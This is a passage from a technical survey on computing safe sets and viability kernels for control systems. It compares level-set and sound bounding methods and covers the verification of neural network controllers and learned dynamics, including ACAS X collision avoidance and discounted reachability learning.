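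Stopping early makes the computed safe set too large even if every other step is exact. In the slow version of the running example, a program that stops when V changes by less than 0.01 per time unit would stop at once and return all of K as safe.

### What the comparisons credit to each method

In the 2005 comparison, Mitchell and colleagues say that viability schemes give one-sided guarantees and that level-set methods are accurate to within less than one grid cell. They state that their own solver aims for the most accurate result and that its error may have either sign. Viability schemes could also handle state constraints and some discontinuous dynamics directly.

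Level sets also give information on both sides of the boundary, so the controller can use the slope of V before the state reaches the boundary. A viability scheme needs a finer grid to match the accuracy of level sets, and halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight.

Mitchell and colleagues tested a level-set solver on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, comparing the computed boundary of the unsafe set with about 240,000 points calculated analytically. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was below 3 per cent of a cell. They also applied computed sets to about 1,600 cases from air traffic over northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. These results support using the solver as a warning system, but they do not prove that its unsafe set contains every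 unsafe state.

Ten years later, Mitchell compared level sets with two methods for linear systems:

| | Level sets | Ellipsoids | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Excellent | Fair | Good |
| Guaranteed inner approximation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outer approximation | No | Uncertain | Yes, at no extra cost |

The accompanying text adds that viability algorithms still need a finer grid to match the accuracy of level sets.

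The choice between accuracy and soundness also arises when the theory is conservative. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability (Extended Version)*, prove that their equations overestimate the unsafe set for a digital controller, but acknowledge that their level-set program does not preserve this guarantee. They chose it for convenience and because such programs had been accurate in practice. They suggest that combining it with a viability scheme might give both accuracy and soundness.

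*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) computes the same set in two ways, with 300 grid points along each of the two axes it compares. The two boundaries differ by 0.0006 on average and 0.0017 at most, which is less than the grid spacing. Both boundaries are numerical, so these differences show how closely the two computations agree, but not how far either is from the true boundary.

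### Accuracy at long horizons

Getting the error below one cell depends on V changing gradually between grid points. In the running example, the slope of V at the zero level is e^T. With T = 5 and a grid spacing of 0.01, V changes by about 1.5 across one cell there, while over the whole kernel it ranges only from -1 to -1/2.

Because the slope is steep, an error of 0.1 in V moves the zero level by only 0.0007. But the kink at x = 1/2 and the zero level now lie in the same cell, so even with exact values at the grid points 0.495 and 0.505, linear interpolation puts the boundary at 0.5018 instead of 0.5034, an error of 16 per cent of a cell. At T = 10 the error is half a cell.

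The error makes the safe set smaller here, but this depends on the values outside the kernel. If g is capped at 1, as before, V rises from about -1/2 to 1 within a single cell at T = 10. Interpolation puts the zero level a third of the way across that cell, wherever the true boundary lies. With grid points at 0.499 and 0.509, the computed boundary is 0.5023. The program therefore classifies 0.502 as safe, even though the state leaves K from there within 5.5 time units.

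Accepting only states where V is below zero by some margin does not solve the problem. If the margin has to cover the change in V across one cell, it must be 1.5 at T = 5. V is never below -1, so no state is accepted.

Mitchell and colleagues criticise stationary equations because the solutions can jump at the boundary, which makes even one-cell accuracy hard to achieve. Their own V is continuous at every finite horizon T, but in the running example it approaches a jump as T grows, so the advantage disappears. Their aircraft test shows that this need not happen, because the errors they measured after the unsafe set had stopped growing were small.

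### What convergence proofs add

A scheme is monotone if raising any input to a step never lowers any output. Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1991 that stable, consistent monotone schemes converge to the viscosity solution. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions had shown in 1984 that the largest error of a monotone scheme is at most proportional to the square root of the grid spacing. For the boat, the error in V at x = 1 shrinks at this rate. It is about 0.028 for a spacing of 0.01, and half that on a grid four times finer. WENO is not monotone, so these theorems do not cover it, and the evidence for its accuracy comes mainly from tests.

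Convergence also does not determine the sign of the error. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a scheme that works backwards through time slices. Each value depends on the next slice in time and on neighbouring values in the same slice. The proof does not cover the neural networks that later approximate the scheme.

In the running example without a cap, with time steps of 0.1 and a horizon of 1, the scheme gives V a slope of 0.9^(-10), about 2.87, beyond 1/2 and puts the boundary at 0.674. The true slope is e, about 2.72, and the true finite-horizon boundary is 0.684. A simpler scheme follows each velocity for one time step and reads V from the previous slice, which gives a slope of 1.1^10, about 2.59, and a boundary of 0.693. As the time step shrinks, both computed boundaries converge to 0.684, the first from below and the second from above.

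An explicit error bound is more useful, as long as it holds at every state. *$L^p$ Estimates for Numerical Approximation of Convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2025) proves bounds on both the largest and the average error of monotone schemes. A bound on the average error alone cannot certify a state, because the average can be small even when the computed values have the wrong sign all along the boundary.

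*HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates V by random sampling, turns a bound E on the total error into a one-sided guarantee. In the convention used here, it certifies a state as safe only if the estimate is below -E and as unsafe only if it is above E, and leaves the states in between undetermined. All the certificates are correct with a chosen probability. More samples and iterations narrow the undetermined band, but the part of the error that comes from simplifying the equation does not shrink with more computation.

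### Bounding every cell from both sides

A separate bound for each cell avoids a single margin for the whole state space. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, by Ihab Tabbara, Eliya Badr and Hussein Sibai, takes this approach. They first posted it in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. It makes four main assumptions:

- Time is discrete, there is no disturbance, and the next state is f(x, u).
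- The program knows a constant L_f such that, under the same control, two next states are at most L_f times as far apart as the original states. It also knows such a constant L_g for g.
- The controls form a finite set. A finite sample of a larger set is enough to prove that a state is safe, but not that it is doomed.
- Leaving the region covered by the grid counts as failure.

If a cell has half-width ε, g differs from its value at the centre by at most L_g ε anywhere in the cell. This gives an upper bound g_hi and a lower bound g_lo. For each control, the program calculates the next state from the centre and draws a box of half-width L_f ε around it. Every cell that meets this box counts as a possible successor. The two bounds on V are then

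V_hi(s) = max{ g_hi(s), min over u of **max** over successors s' of V_hi(s') },

V_lo(s) = max{ g_lo(s), min over u of **min** over successors s' of V_lo(s') }.

V_hi assumes the worst successor cell and V_lo the best one. If V_hi is negative, every state in the cell can stay safe forever. If V_lo is zero or positive, every state in the cell must eventually fail (the paper counts g = 0 as failure). The program can split the remaining cells and repeat the calculation.

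In a discrete version of the running example, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, where u is -1/2, 0 or 1/2, so the kernel is again [-1/2, 1/2]. With cells 0.002 wide, V_hi certifies that states with |x| ≤ 0.498 are in the kernel, and V_lo certifies that states with |x| > 0.522 are outside it. This leaves 12 cells undecided on each side. Halving the cell width moves the limits to 0.499 and 0.511.

The program starts V_hi at g_hi and V_lo at g_lo, and both rise from round to round. V_lo is valid after every round, and if it reaches zero in a cell by round k, every trajectory from that cell fails within k steps. V_hi is valid only once it has stopped changing. Each round takes only maxima and minima of existing values, so V_hi can take only finitely many values and must stop changing after finitely many rounds. The program therefore needs no stopping tolerance, unlike a level-set solver.

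The first version of the paper discounted future values in this calculation. The revision removes the discount for the problem of staying safe forever and explains why a discount cannot work. Along a trajectory that stays safe forever, the discounted safety margin tends to zero, so V is exactly zero at every safe state and V_hi can never be negative there.

The guarantee covers only the sampling instants. In one example, a car moves 0.3 units between samples and must avoid a disc of radius 1.3. If it drives straight, it could be outside the disc at two successive samples and still cut about 0.009 units into it between them. Tabbara and colleagues leave continuous time to future work. They note that a validated solver could bound the error from integrating the equations of motion between samples.

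### Five case studies and a comparison with ROCS

The main experiments solve a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a target without first hitting an obstacle. They ran on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. The Dubins car in the table moves at constant speed and controls only its turn rate.

| System | State variables | Controls | Computation time | Volume classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
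| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | None | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Dubins car, one uniform grid | 3 | 3 | 2.86 s | 83.5% |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 5 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Vehicle with controlled acceleration in the plane | 4 | 9 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Kinematic bicycle | 5 | 9 | 64 s | 11.5% |

The bicycle's result is from the eighth refinement, because the ninth ran out of memory.

For the Dubins car, Tabbara and colleagues also computed the set of states that can stay safe forever. Of 1,728,000 cells, the program certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as doomed, and left about 17 per cent undecided. They ran a 1,000-step simulation from one random state in each safe cell, and the guaranteed margin held every time. From nine states in each doomed cell, they followed every possible control sequence, and all failed by the predicted time. These simulations test the program, while the guarantee for the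 untested states in these cells comes from the proof.

On the reach-avoid problem for the same car, the new method took under 3 seconds and certified a larger set of winning states than either run of ROCS 2.0, a toolbox that computes controllers with formal guarantees. ROCS took 18 seconds with a similar smallest cell size and 1,443 seconds with a finer one. The new method also gives numerical margins and proves that some states are losing, whereas ROCS gives a yes-or-no answer and generally cannot prove that the states it rejects are losing.

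A level-set toolbox took 8,046 seconds to compute a result for a horizon of 25 seconds, without a guarantee. Running times reflect the software and hardware as well as the method. Weekly and Bayen solve a different game, on a four-dimensional grid of about a million cells, in 16 milliseconds. In the first version of the paper, the toolbox used on a coarse grid labelled some states as safe that it labelled as unsafe on a grid ten times finer, both for the Dubins car and for aircraft evasion. This is stronger evidence than the running time against relying on a level-set result that has no error bound.

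The revised paper also proves how quickly the bounds tighten in the discounted reach-avoid problem. Each bound is within 2Lε/(1 - γ) of the true value, where γ is the discount factor and L is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the obstacle and target functions. The theorem requires that trajectories never leave the grid and that γL_f is less than 1, so that discounting outweighs the rate at which nearby states separate. For the Dubins car, L_f is about 1.35, so γ must be below 0.741. In 40 runs that met these conditions, the largest gap between the two bounds was 63 to 73 per cent of the theoretical limit. The theorem does not cover the Dubins run in the table, which uses γ = 0.96, but that run's classifications are still sound. The theorem also gives no rate for the undiscounted problem of staying safe forever.

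### Storing a function or a set

For any number c, a cell has V_hi < c exactly when it has g_hi < c and some control leads from it only to cells with V_hi < c. The cells with V_hi < c therefore form the largest collection in which the controller can keep the state while g stays below c. An algorithm that repeatedly removes cells without such a control would find the same collection. V_hi gives these collections for every c, and the one for c = 0 is the certified safe set.

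Soundness therefore depends on whether a program accounts for discretisation error, not on whether it stores a set or a function. Set-valued algorithms also lose their guarantee if they omit the inflation that covers this error, and a value-function method is sound if it counts every cell's error against the controller. The certified boundary then follows the edges of whole cells, so this method cannot match the sub-cell accuracy that level-set solvers often achieve.

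## How is a safe set computed when a neural network is in the loop?

A neural network can serve as the controller, as the model of the plant, or as a source of proposed actions that a filter checks, and each role requires a different safe set. A network with hundreds of neurons has no simple formula for its behavior over a whole region of states, so verification programs prove bounds on its output over small cells. The safe-set computation then treats every value within those bounds as possible.

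### What is left to choose

If the network is a fixed controller, there is no control left to choose. In the running example, where the velocity is x + u, a network that always outputs zero keeps the system within its constraints only if it starts at 0, although the viability kernel is [-1/2, 1/2].

Usually only bounds on the network's output are known, so the system must stay within its constraints for every output the bounds allow. The states from which it does form an invariance kernel, with the network's output treated as an unknown input to the system. This kernel lies inside the viability kernel and can be much smaller.

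If the network models the plant, the control can still be chosen freely, and the task is to compute a viability kernel for the learned dynamics. If the network only proposes actions, the safe set is a viable set of the plant and does not depend on the network. A filter then accepts or replaces each proposal using the regulation map, which gives the controls that keep the state inside the safe set.

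### From a network to a set of possible outputs

Suppose a verification program proves that a controller's output lies in [-0.47, -0.43] for every x in [0.40, 0.43], and in [0.43, 0.47] for every x in [-0.43, -0.40]. At x = 0.43 the velocity is then between -0.04 and 0, so the state cannot move outwards. Nor can it move outwards at x = -0.43, by the same argument. Networks with the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, so only one trajectory starts from each state. The interval [-0.43, 0.43] is therefore invariant.

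A digital controller needs the bounds to hold over the whole cell, not just at its end. If it samples a state in [0.40, 0.43], the output it holds until the next sample moves the state inwards or leaves it in place. Nothing is known about the output below 0.40, but even full outward control takes about 0.033 time units to move the state from 0.40 to 0.43, so sampling every 0.03 time units is enough.

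The states between 0.43 and 0.5 remain undecided because the proven bounds do not extend to them. At 0.45, for example, the network might output -0.47, which would move the state inwards, or -0.40, which would let it drift outwards.

One way to compute such bounds is interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron separately. Suppose a network computes u = p - q for positive x, where the two neurons have the values p = x and q = 2.08x. Over the cell [0.40, 0.43], its true output, -1.08x, ranges from -0.464 to -0.432, but interval arithmetic gives [-0.494, -0.402]. The upper bound is too loose because it pairs the largest p with the smallest q, which never occur at the same x. At x = 0.43 this bound would allow an outward velocity of 0.028, so the test fails.

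One remedy is to split the cell. Over [0.415, 0.43], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of -0.433, and the test passes. The program can also carry formulas in x, instead of plain intervals, from layer to layer. This gives p - q = -1.08x and recovers the exact range. ReluVal, a widely used verification program, uses both methods.

When a controller picks from a short list of actions, the bound for a cell is the list of all actions that the network picks somewhere in it. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) computes these lists for a car that has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. For 341,523 cells, ReluVal took 73 seconds, while an older program, Reluplex, took almost 16 hours. Running the network at 100 random points in each cell took 173 seconds and missed an action in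 one cell, which is enough to invalidate a proof.

The goal is to show that the car always reaches the top. Loose bounds can make a cell appear among its own successors, which means the car might be stuck there, so the program splits such cells until none remains. A proof of safety does not need this splitting, since a state may stay in a safe cell forever.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also works with the set of possible actions in each cell. It varies the control period and considers the limit in which the controller acts continuously.

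### Errors that grow and errors that do not

Loose bounds are most harmful when a program follows a set of states forward for many steps. In the discrete version of the running example, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. The network outputs -1.08x, clipped to the range from -1/2 to 1/2. Near the starting states used here, the true next state is 0.992x, so the state moves slowly towards zero.

A program starts with the interval [0.42, 0.43]. At each step it bounds the network's output u over the current interval of states x, then combines the two ranges as if x and u were independent. The interval grows by about 21 per cent per step at first. After 27 steps it extends beyond 1, so the program cannot exclude a violation, even though all the true states are then near 0.34. Tighter bounds slow this growth, but each step still starts from a set that includes the errors of all earlier steps. In *Learning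 Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) name long horizons and high dimensions as the main practical limits of such verification.

An invariance proof can succeed with the same crude bounds. The program divides [-0.43, 0.43] into 86 cells of width 0.01. From a cell [a, a + 0.01] with a ≥ 0, the next state is at most 0.992a + 0.011, which never exceeds 0.428. By symmetry, every cell leads back into the interval, so a state that starts there never leaves. The error doesn't accumulate over time because the program only has to check one step against a fixed set.

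The set must be one where the network moves the state inwards from the boundary by at least that one error. With cells wider than about 0.032, the error exceeds this distance at the outermost cell, so the test fails there. If a controller only holds the state on the boundary, no cell size works. The other difficulty is finding a suitable set.

### Two ways to check a collision avoidance system

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of a possible collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its decision table is too large for some certified hardware, and a neural network can store an approximation in about a thousandth of the space. Because the network does not reproduce the table exactly, its safety needs a separate proof.

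*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbing or descending, and HorizontalCAS advises turning. The method starts from the cells in which an encounter can begin and works forwards in time. For each cell, it considers every advisory the network could give there, computes a region that bounds the aircraft's relative position one second later, and adds every cell the region touches to the set of reachable cells. At every step, it also adds the cells in which a new intruder may appear.

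If the set stops changing and contains no near-collision, no later step can lead to one, so the program has found an invariant set inside K. The set contains more states than the aircraft can reach, but every state in it is safe.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
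| Set stops changing after | 29 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Proven separation | 530 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |
| Near-collision | Below 100 feet | Below 500 feet |

Times are measured from when the aircraft lose separation in the other direction, and the separations are those in the final set. For HorizontalCAS, the result also holds between the one-second steps, because the aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their distance can therefore shrink by at most 385 feet in a second, which leaves them more than 500 feet apart.

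These guarantees depend on how the pilots behave. VerticalCAS remains provably safe if the intruder flies level and the pilot's acceleration differs from the assumed value by no more than 5 feet per second squared. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, near-collisions become reachable because the network keeps reversing its advice before the pilot has acted on it. Blocking a second reversal makes the system provably safe again. For HorizontalCAS, the proof fails if the turn rates deviate even slightly from the assumed values, or if the intruder is as fast as the aircraft itself. The proof may fail only because the bounds are loose, even when the system is safe. Networks retrained to give warnings earlier were proved safe with turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

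Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, work backwards and avoid verifying the network altogether. They examine 45 networks for unmanned aircraft and change the system slightly, so that it rounds the state to a grid before running a network. Each network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and the program can simply run it on those that matter. This technique, quantised-state backreachability, has four steps:

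1. Divide the near-collision states into small pieces, each with a last advisory.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they followed that advisory.
3. Keep only the rounded states for which a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If every backward path ends before reaching a possible start, no encounter in the system with rounding leads to a near-collision, however long it lasts. Bak and Tran point out that the original system, without rounding, may still be unsafe. An engineer could remove this difference by building the rounding into the aircraft.

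The attempt to prove safety under all operating conditions failed within about a minute. The program found encounters that end in a near-collision, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed in them. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The proof succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes, when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The original system failed again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, at 964.1 feet per second.

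Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions in each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. The own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of them, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

With the speeds fixed as in HorizontalCAS, the backward proof took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours. This is far less than 227, even though the networks are larger. However, the proof covers only the rounded system and checks for near-collisions only once per second. In the proof for fast aircraft, two planes can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time.

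### Invariant sets without a grid

A grid that needs 74 million cells for three variables is hard to extend to more. Another approach is to look for a single invariant set with a simple shape and verify it as a whole. Boxes are the easiest shape to verify, but they are rarely invariant. For a vehicle with position p and speed v, any box that includes positive speeds fails because p is still increasing at its right-hand edge.

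Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, apply a linear change of coordinates, which turns boxes into slanted ones. They combine proven bounds on the network with interval bounds on the dynamics, then follow a box through a single trajectory of an auxiliary system to get a family of nested invariant boxes. They demonstrate the method on a system with eight state variables.

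*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) instead uses an invertible neural network, whose mapping can be undone exactly, to translate states into new coordinates where the candidate set is always the same cube. Training adjusts the mapping until sampled states from the cube stay in it for three steps, with extra weight on the states that were hardest to keep inside. A verification program, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that every state in the cube is in the cube again after one step. Flaws in the training can make this proof fail, but a proof that succeeds is still valid.

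The method found an invariant set for each of the 45 controllers in the test without changing them. A comparison method found none, but it normally adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch this off.

| System | State variables | Controllers | Volume of the sets found | Volume of the box preferred by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 1.8 |
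| Pole on a cart | 4 | 20 | 0.03 to 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 51.2 |

For the aircraft, the sets have less than 0.03 per cent of the preferred volume. On average they extend over about 2 units in three of the six variables, but they fill only about 0.3 per cent of the smallest box around them. An operator would have difficulty starting the aircraft inside such a thin set. Nobody has computed the largest invariant sets of these systems, so the largest possible size of the sets is unknown.

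The result holds for unlimited time in the discretised model, but the motion between samples needs a separate error bound. The proof shows only that the state stays in the set, so establishing safety also requires checking that the set lies inside K.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines the set by an inequality on a function and finds that function by solving an optimisation problem. A solution proves that the set is invariant and that every trajectory starting in it converges to the system's equilibrium.

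Some methods for fixed controllers guarantee safety only for a limited time. Forward computations have trouble when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, because a single convex set around all its possible positions also covers the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses this example to argue for working backwards from the obstacle to find the states that lead to it under the network's control. A network generally cannot be run backwards, so Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, compute sets that contain all of these states. Their refinements make the sets up to 88 per cent less conservative. A robot that starts outside the sets is safe over the chosen time horizon.

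Xu and colleagues first compute sets from which some control reaches a target safely, and then train a network to steer through them. The proof for these sets assumes the best available control, which the network may not output, so the researchers test the trained network on samples to obtain a statistical guarantee.

| Work | System covered by the guarantee | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | The network, with bounded aircraft motion | Unlimited once the set stops changing |
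| Bak and Tran | The network with rounded inputs, checked once per second | Unlimited |
| Song and colleagues | The network with a discretised plant | Unlimited |
| Rober and colleagues | The network | A chosen horizon |
| Xu and colleagues | The network, with a chosen probability | A fixed number of steps |

### A kernel for learned dynamics

When the network describes the plant, the program has to find a suitable control for each cell from infinitely many options. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, divide the state space into box-shaped cells and remove any cell from which they cannot prove that the state can return to the remaining set. They search for a control by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works for networks of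 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The size of each problem grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve it can grow much faster.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) replaces the optimisation with a short list of tests. It models the next state as the sum of a known formula and a network that corrects it. The network may use other activation functions, such as tanh. For each box of states, the program computes lower and upper bounds on every coordinate of the next state, both linear in the control u. The bounds for the known formula come from a Taylor expansion with a bounded remainder, and those for the network come from layer-by-layer formulas like those described above.

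Linear bounds help because a few tests can then cover the whole control range, as the running example shows. From the cell [0.42, 0.43], the next state lies between 0.462 + 0.1u and 0.473 + 0.1u. If the current candidate set is [-0.49, 0.49], then whether this interval fits inside the set can change only where one of its ends crosses an edge of the set, which happens at u = 0.17 and u = 0.28. These values divide the control range [-1/2, 1/2] into three pieces, so it is enough to test one value of u in each. The interval fits only for the piece below 0.17.

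With two control inputs, the crossings are lines that cut the control set into polygons, and the program tests one point in each. The program keeps a box if a single control brings every state in the box back into the candidate set, for every value within the bounds. Otherwise, it halves the box and tries again, down to a minimum width. Requiring a single control avoids the gap in the racing paper's proof, where the right control depended on an error unavailable to the controller.

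As on a grid, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, and the remaining boxes form an inner approximation of the kernel. A second computation uses the rejection rule of Monnet and colleagues to find boxes that lie outside the kernel. Boxes in neither group are undecided.

Ye and colleagues test the method on two problems, each with two state variables. In the first, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, travelling at 6 metres per second, must stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car's model is a network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, trained to imitate a standard set of steering equations. In the second, a vehicle with limited thrust must stay in a square region of a turbulent flow that does not change with time. A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons approximates the flow. The table gives the time to compute the inner approximation on a desktop computer with a graphics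 card.

| Smallest boxes per axis | Lane, steering up to 5° | Lane, steering up to 10° | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 s | 0.22 s | |
| 64 | 0.56 s | 0.34 s | |
| 128 | 0.91 s | 0.31 s | |
| 256 | 1.14 s | 0.36 s | |
| 512 | 1.49 s | 0.51 s | |
| 1,024 | 3.81 s | 0.86 s | 79.5 s |
| 2,048 | | | 245.1 s |
| 4,096 | | | 2,056.3 s |

In both problems the undecided region shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Ye and colleagues show this in plots but give no areas, so it is hard to tell how close the inner and outer sets get.

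The guarantee covers the network, not the real vehicle. The flow network has a mean squared error of 0.000348, which corresponds to a typical velocity error of about 0.02, compared with a maximum thrust of 0.5 in each direction. But this is an average over test samples, and the error at a particular state may be much larger. A box can also pass the test with no margin, and then any model error in the wrong direction takes the real vehicle out of the set. With a proven bound on the error, one could treat the error as a disturbance and enlarge every predicted box to cover it. Ye and colleagues leave robustness to uncertainty for future work.

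Higher dimensions are also untested. At the finest resolution, the flow problem has up to 16.8 million boxes, and a third state variable would raise this to 69 billion. Many boxes never need splitting, and the tests can run in parallel, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. More control inputs also add computation, because the number of pieces the control set is divided into grows quickly with its dimension.

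### When the network only proposes

The tests on the control set also provide the safe controls that a safety filter needs. For each box in the inner approximation, the controls that pass form a finite union of convex pieces, and every control in this union is safe for every state in the box. Together, these unions form an inner approximation of the regulation map.

In the running example, the filter allows any control up to 0.17 in the cell [0.42, 0.43]. If the state is 0.425 and a network proposes 0.30, that control would lead to 0.4975, outside the set, so the filter outputs 0.17 instead, which leads to 0.4845. A proposal of -0.2 passes unchanged. The filter also rejects 0.20, which would keep the state 0.425 in the set, because it would take 0.43, a state in the same cell, out of the set.

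The guarantee depends on the plant model, an accurate measurement of the state and a filter that responds in time. The network can be any size and can be retrained without affecting the guarantee.

A planner can use the set directly instead of correcting a proposal. Li and colleagues let an optimiser choose the best sequence of controls among those that keep the predicted state in the invariant set. Since every state in the set has a control that keeps it there, the optimiser always has a solution at the next step. The planner in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* has the same property for its racing paths, and only needs to check the points where one path segment ends and the next begins. The property holds only if the car behaves as the planner's model predicts.

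One can also check in advance whether a particular network needs the filter. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an invariant set and a rule for which controls are allowed at each state. It then uses a verification program to check whether the network breaks the rule at any state in the set. If it never does, the system stays safe over any number of control cycles without a filter. The program has to examine only a single decision of the network, because the proof for the invariant set already covers the motion of the plant. If the program finds a violation, the set is still valid, and the network can run behind a filter that enforces the rule.

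## What is lost when the safe set itself is learned?

A neural network can store a value function or a safe set for systems with far too many state variables for a grid, but it doesn't guarantee that the states it accepts are safe. Many learning methods also use a discount factor, which can change the set they compute even before the network adds its own errors. Newer methods preserve the correct set in theory, but any guarantee about a trained network still requires repairing it or bounding its errors.

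### Why learning methods discount

For a system that moves in steps, the undiscounted value function satisfies

V(x) = max{ g(x), min over u of V(x') },

where x' is the next state under the control u. A learning program does not know V, so it puts its current estimate on the right-hand side, fits a network to the result and repeats. This works reliably if the recursion is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two candidate functions by at least a fixed factor below 1. There is then exactly one solution, and every starting guess leads to it. The undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, as its many solutions show.

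Jaime Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 in 2019. In the sign convention used here, their recursion is

**V(x) = (1 - γ) g(x) + γ max{ g(x), min over u of V(x') }.**

V is multiplied by γ on the right-hand side, so each round shrinks errors by that factor. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this contraction lets temporal-difference learning, which updates estimates from observed transitions, converge to the unique solution. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

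That solution can have the wrong zero level. In a discrete-time version of the running example, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1/2 and g(x) = min(|x| - 1, 1). The kernel is [-1/2, 1/2]. From a state just outside it, the controller can only delay a violation. The discounted value is a weighted average of the values of g along the way, which are negative until the violation. If the violation is far enough in the future, these negative values outweigh the later positive ones, and the discounted value is negative even though the state is outside the kernel.

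| γ | Largest accepted x | Rounds needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.678 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.562 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.50002 | 69 |

With γ = 0.9, the state 0.6 has a value of about -0.18 and is accepted as safe, although it leaves K in 17 steps even under the best control. An exact solution can err only by accepting unsafe states. Mixing in g(x) never raises the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the discounted value is never above the undiscounted one, and the accepted set always contains the kernel. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore equates the sign of V with safety only in the limit as γ tends to 1.

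A contraction factor γ close to 1 makes learning sensitive to small fitting errors. Lee and colleagues quote a standard bound for contractions: if each round's fit is off by at most δ and the controller is otherwise chosen exactly, the resulting controller's value can differ from the best one by up to 2γδ/(1 - γ)². For δ = 0.001, this is 0.18 with γ = 0.9 and 19.8 with γ = 0.99. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the second bound is uninformative for a function that ranges from -1 to 1.

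*Contract2Reach* needs no discount because its discretisation makes the equation for each time slice a contraction. With equal steps in time and along the trajectory, errors within a slice halve in every round, but any error left in a finished slice enters the next at full weight. If each of 100 slices adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total can reach 0.1. The method also covers only a finite horizon.

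Discounted values are already in use on real vehicles. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learn one from recordings of extreme driving and use it as a cost when training a controller. On slippery roads, the controller reached its goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins. These test results do not establish that the learned set is safe.

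### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount without averaging. They write their theory for reaching a target and note that the safety version is analogous. In the notation used here, that version is

V(x) = inf over controls of sup over t ≥ 0 of e^(-λt) g(x(t)), with λ > 0.

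Multiplying g by a positive number cannot change its sign. If optimal controls exist, V is therefore positive exactly when every control leads to a violation. Over a step of length σ, the function satisfies

V(x) = inf over controls of max{ sup over t in [0, σ] of e^(-λt) g(x(t)), e^(-λσ) V(x(σ)) }.

If two candidate functions differ by at most E, the last terms differ by at most e^(-λσ)E. Taking a maximum or an infimum cannot enlarge that difference, so the recursion is a contraction with factor e^(-λσ). The experiments use λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, which gives a factor of about 0.905. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already defined a discounted value whose sign decides membership for the related problem of reaching a target without violating constraints.

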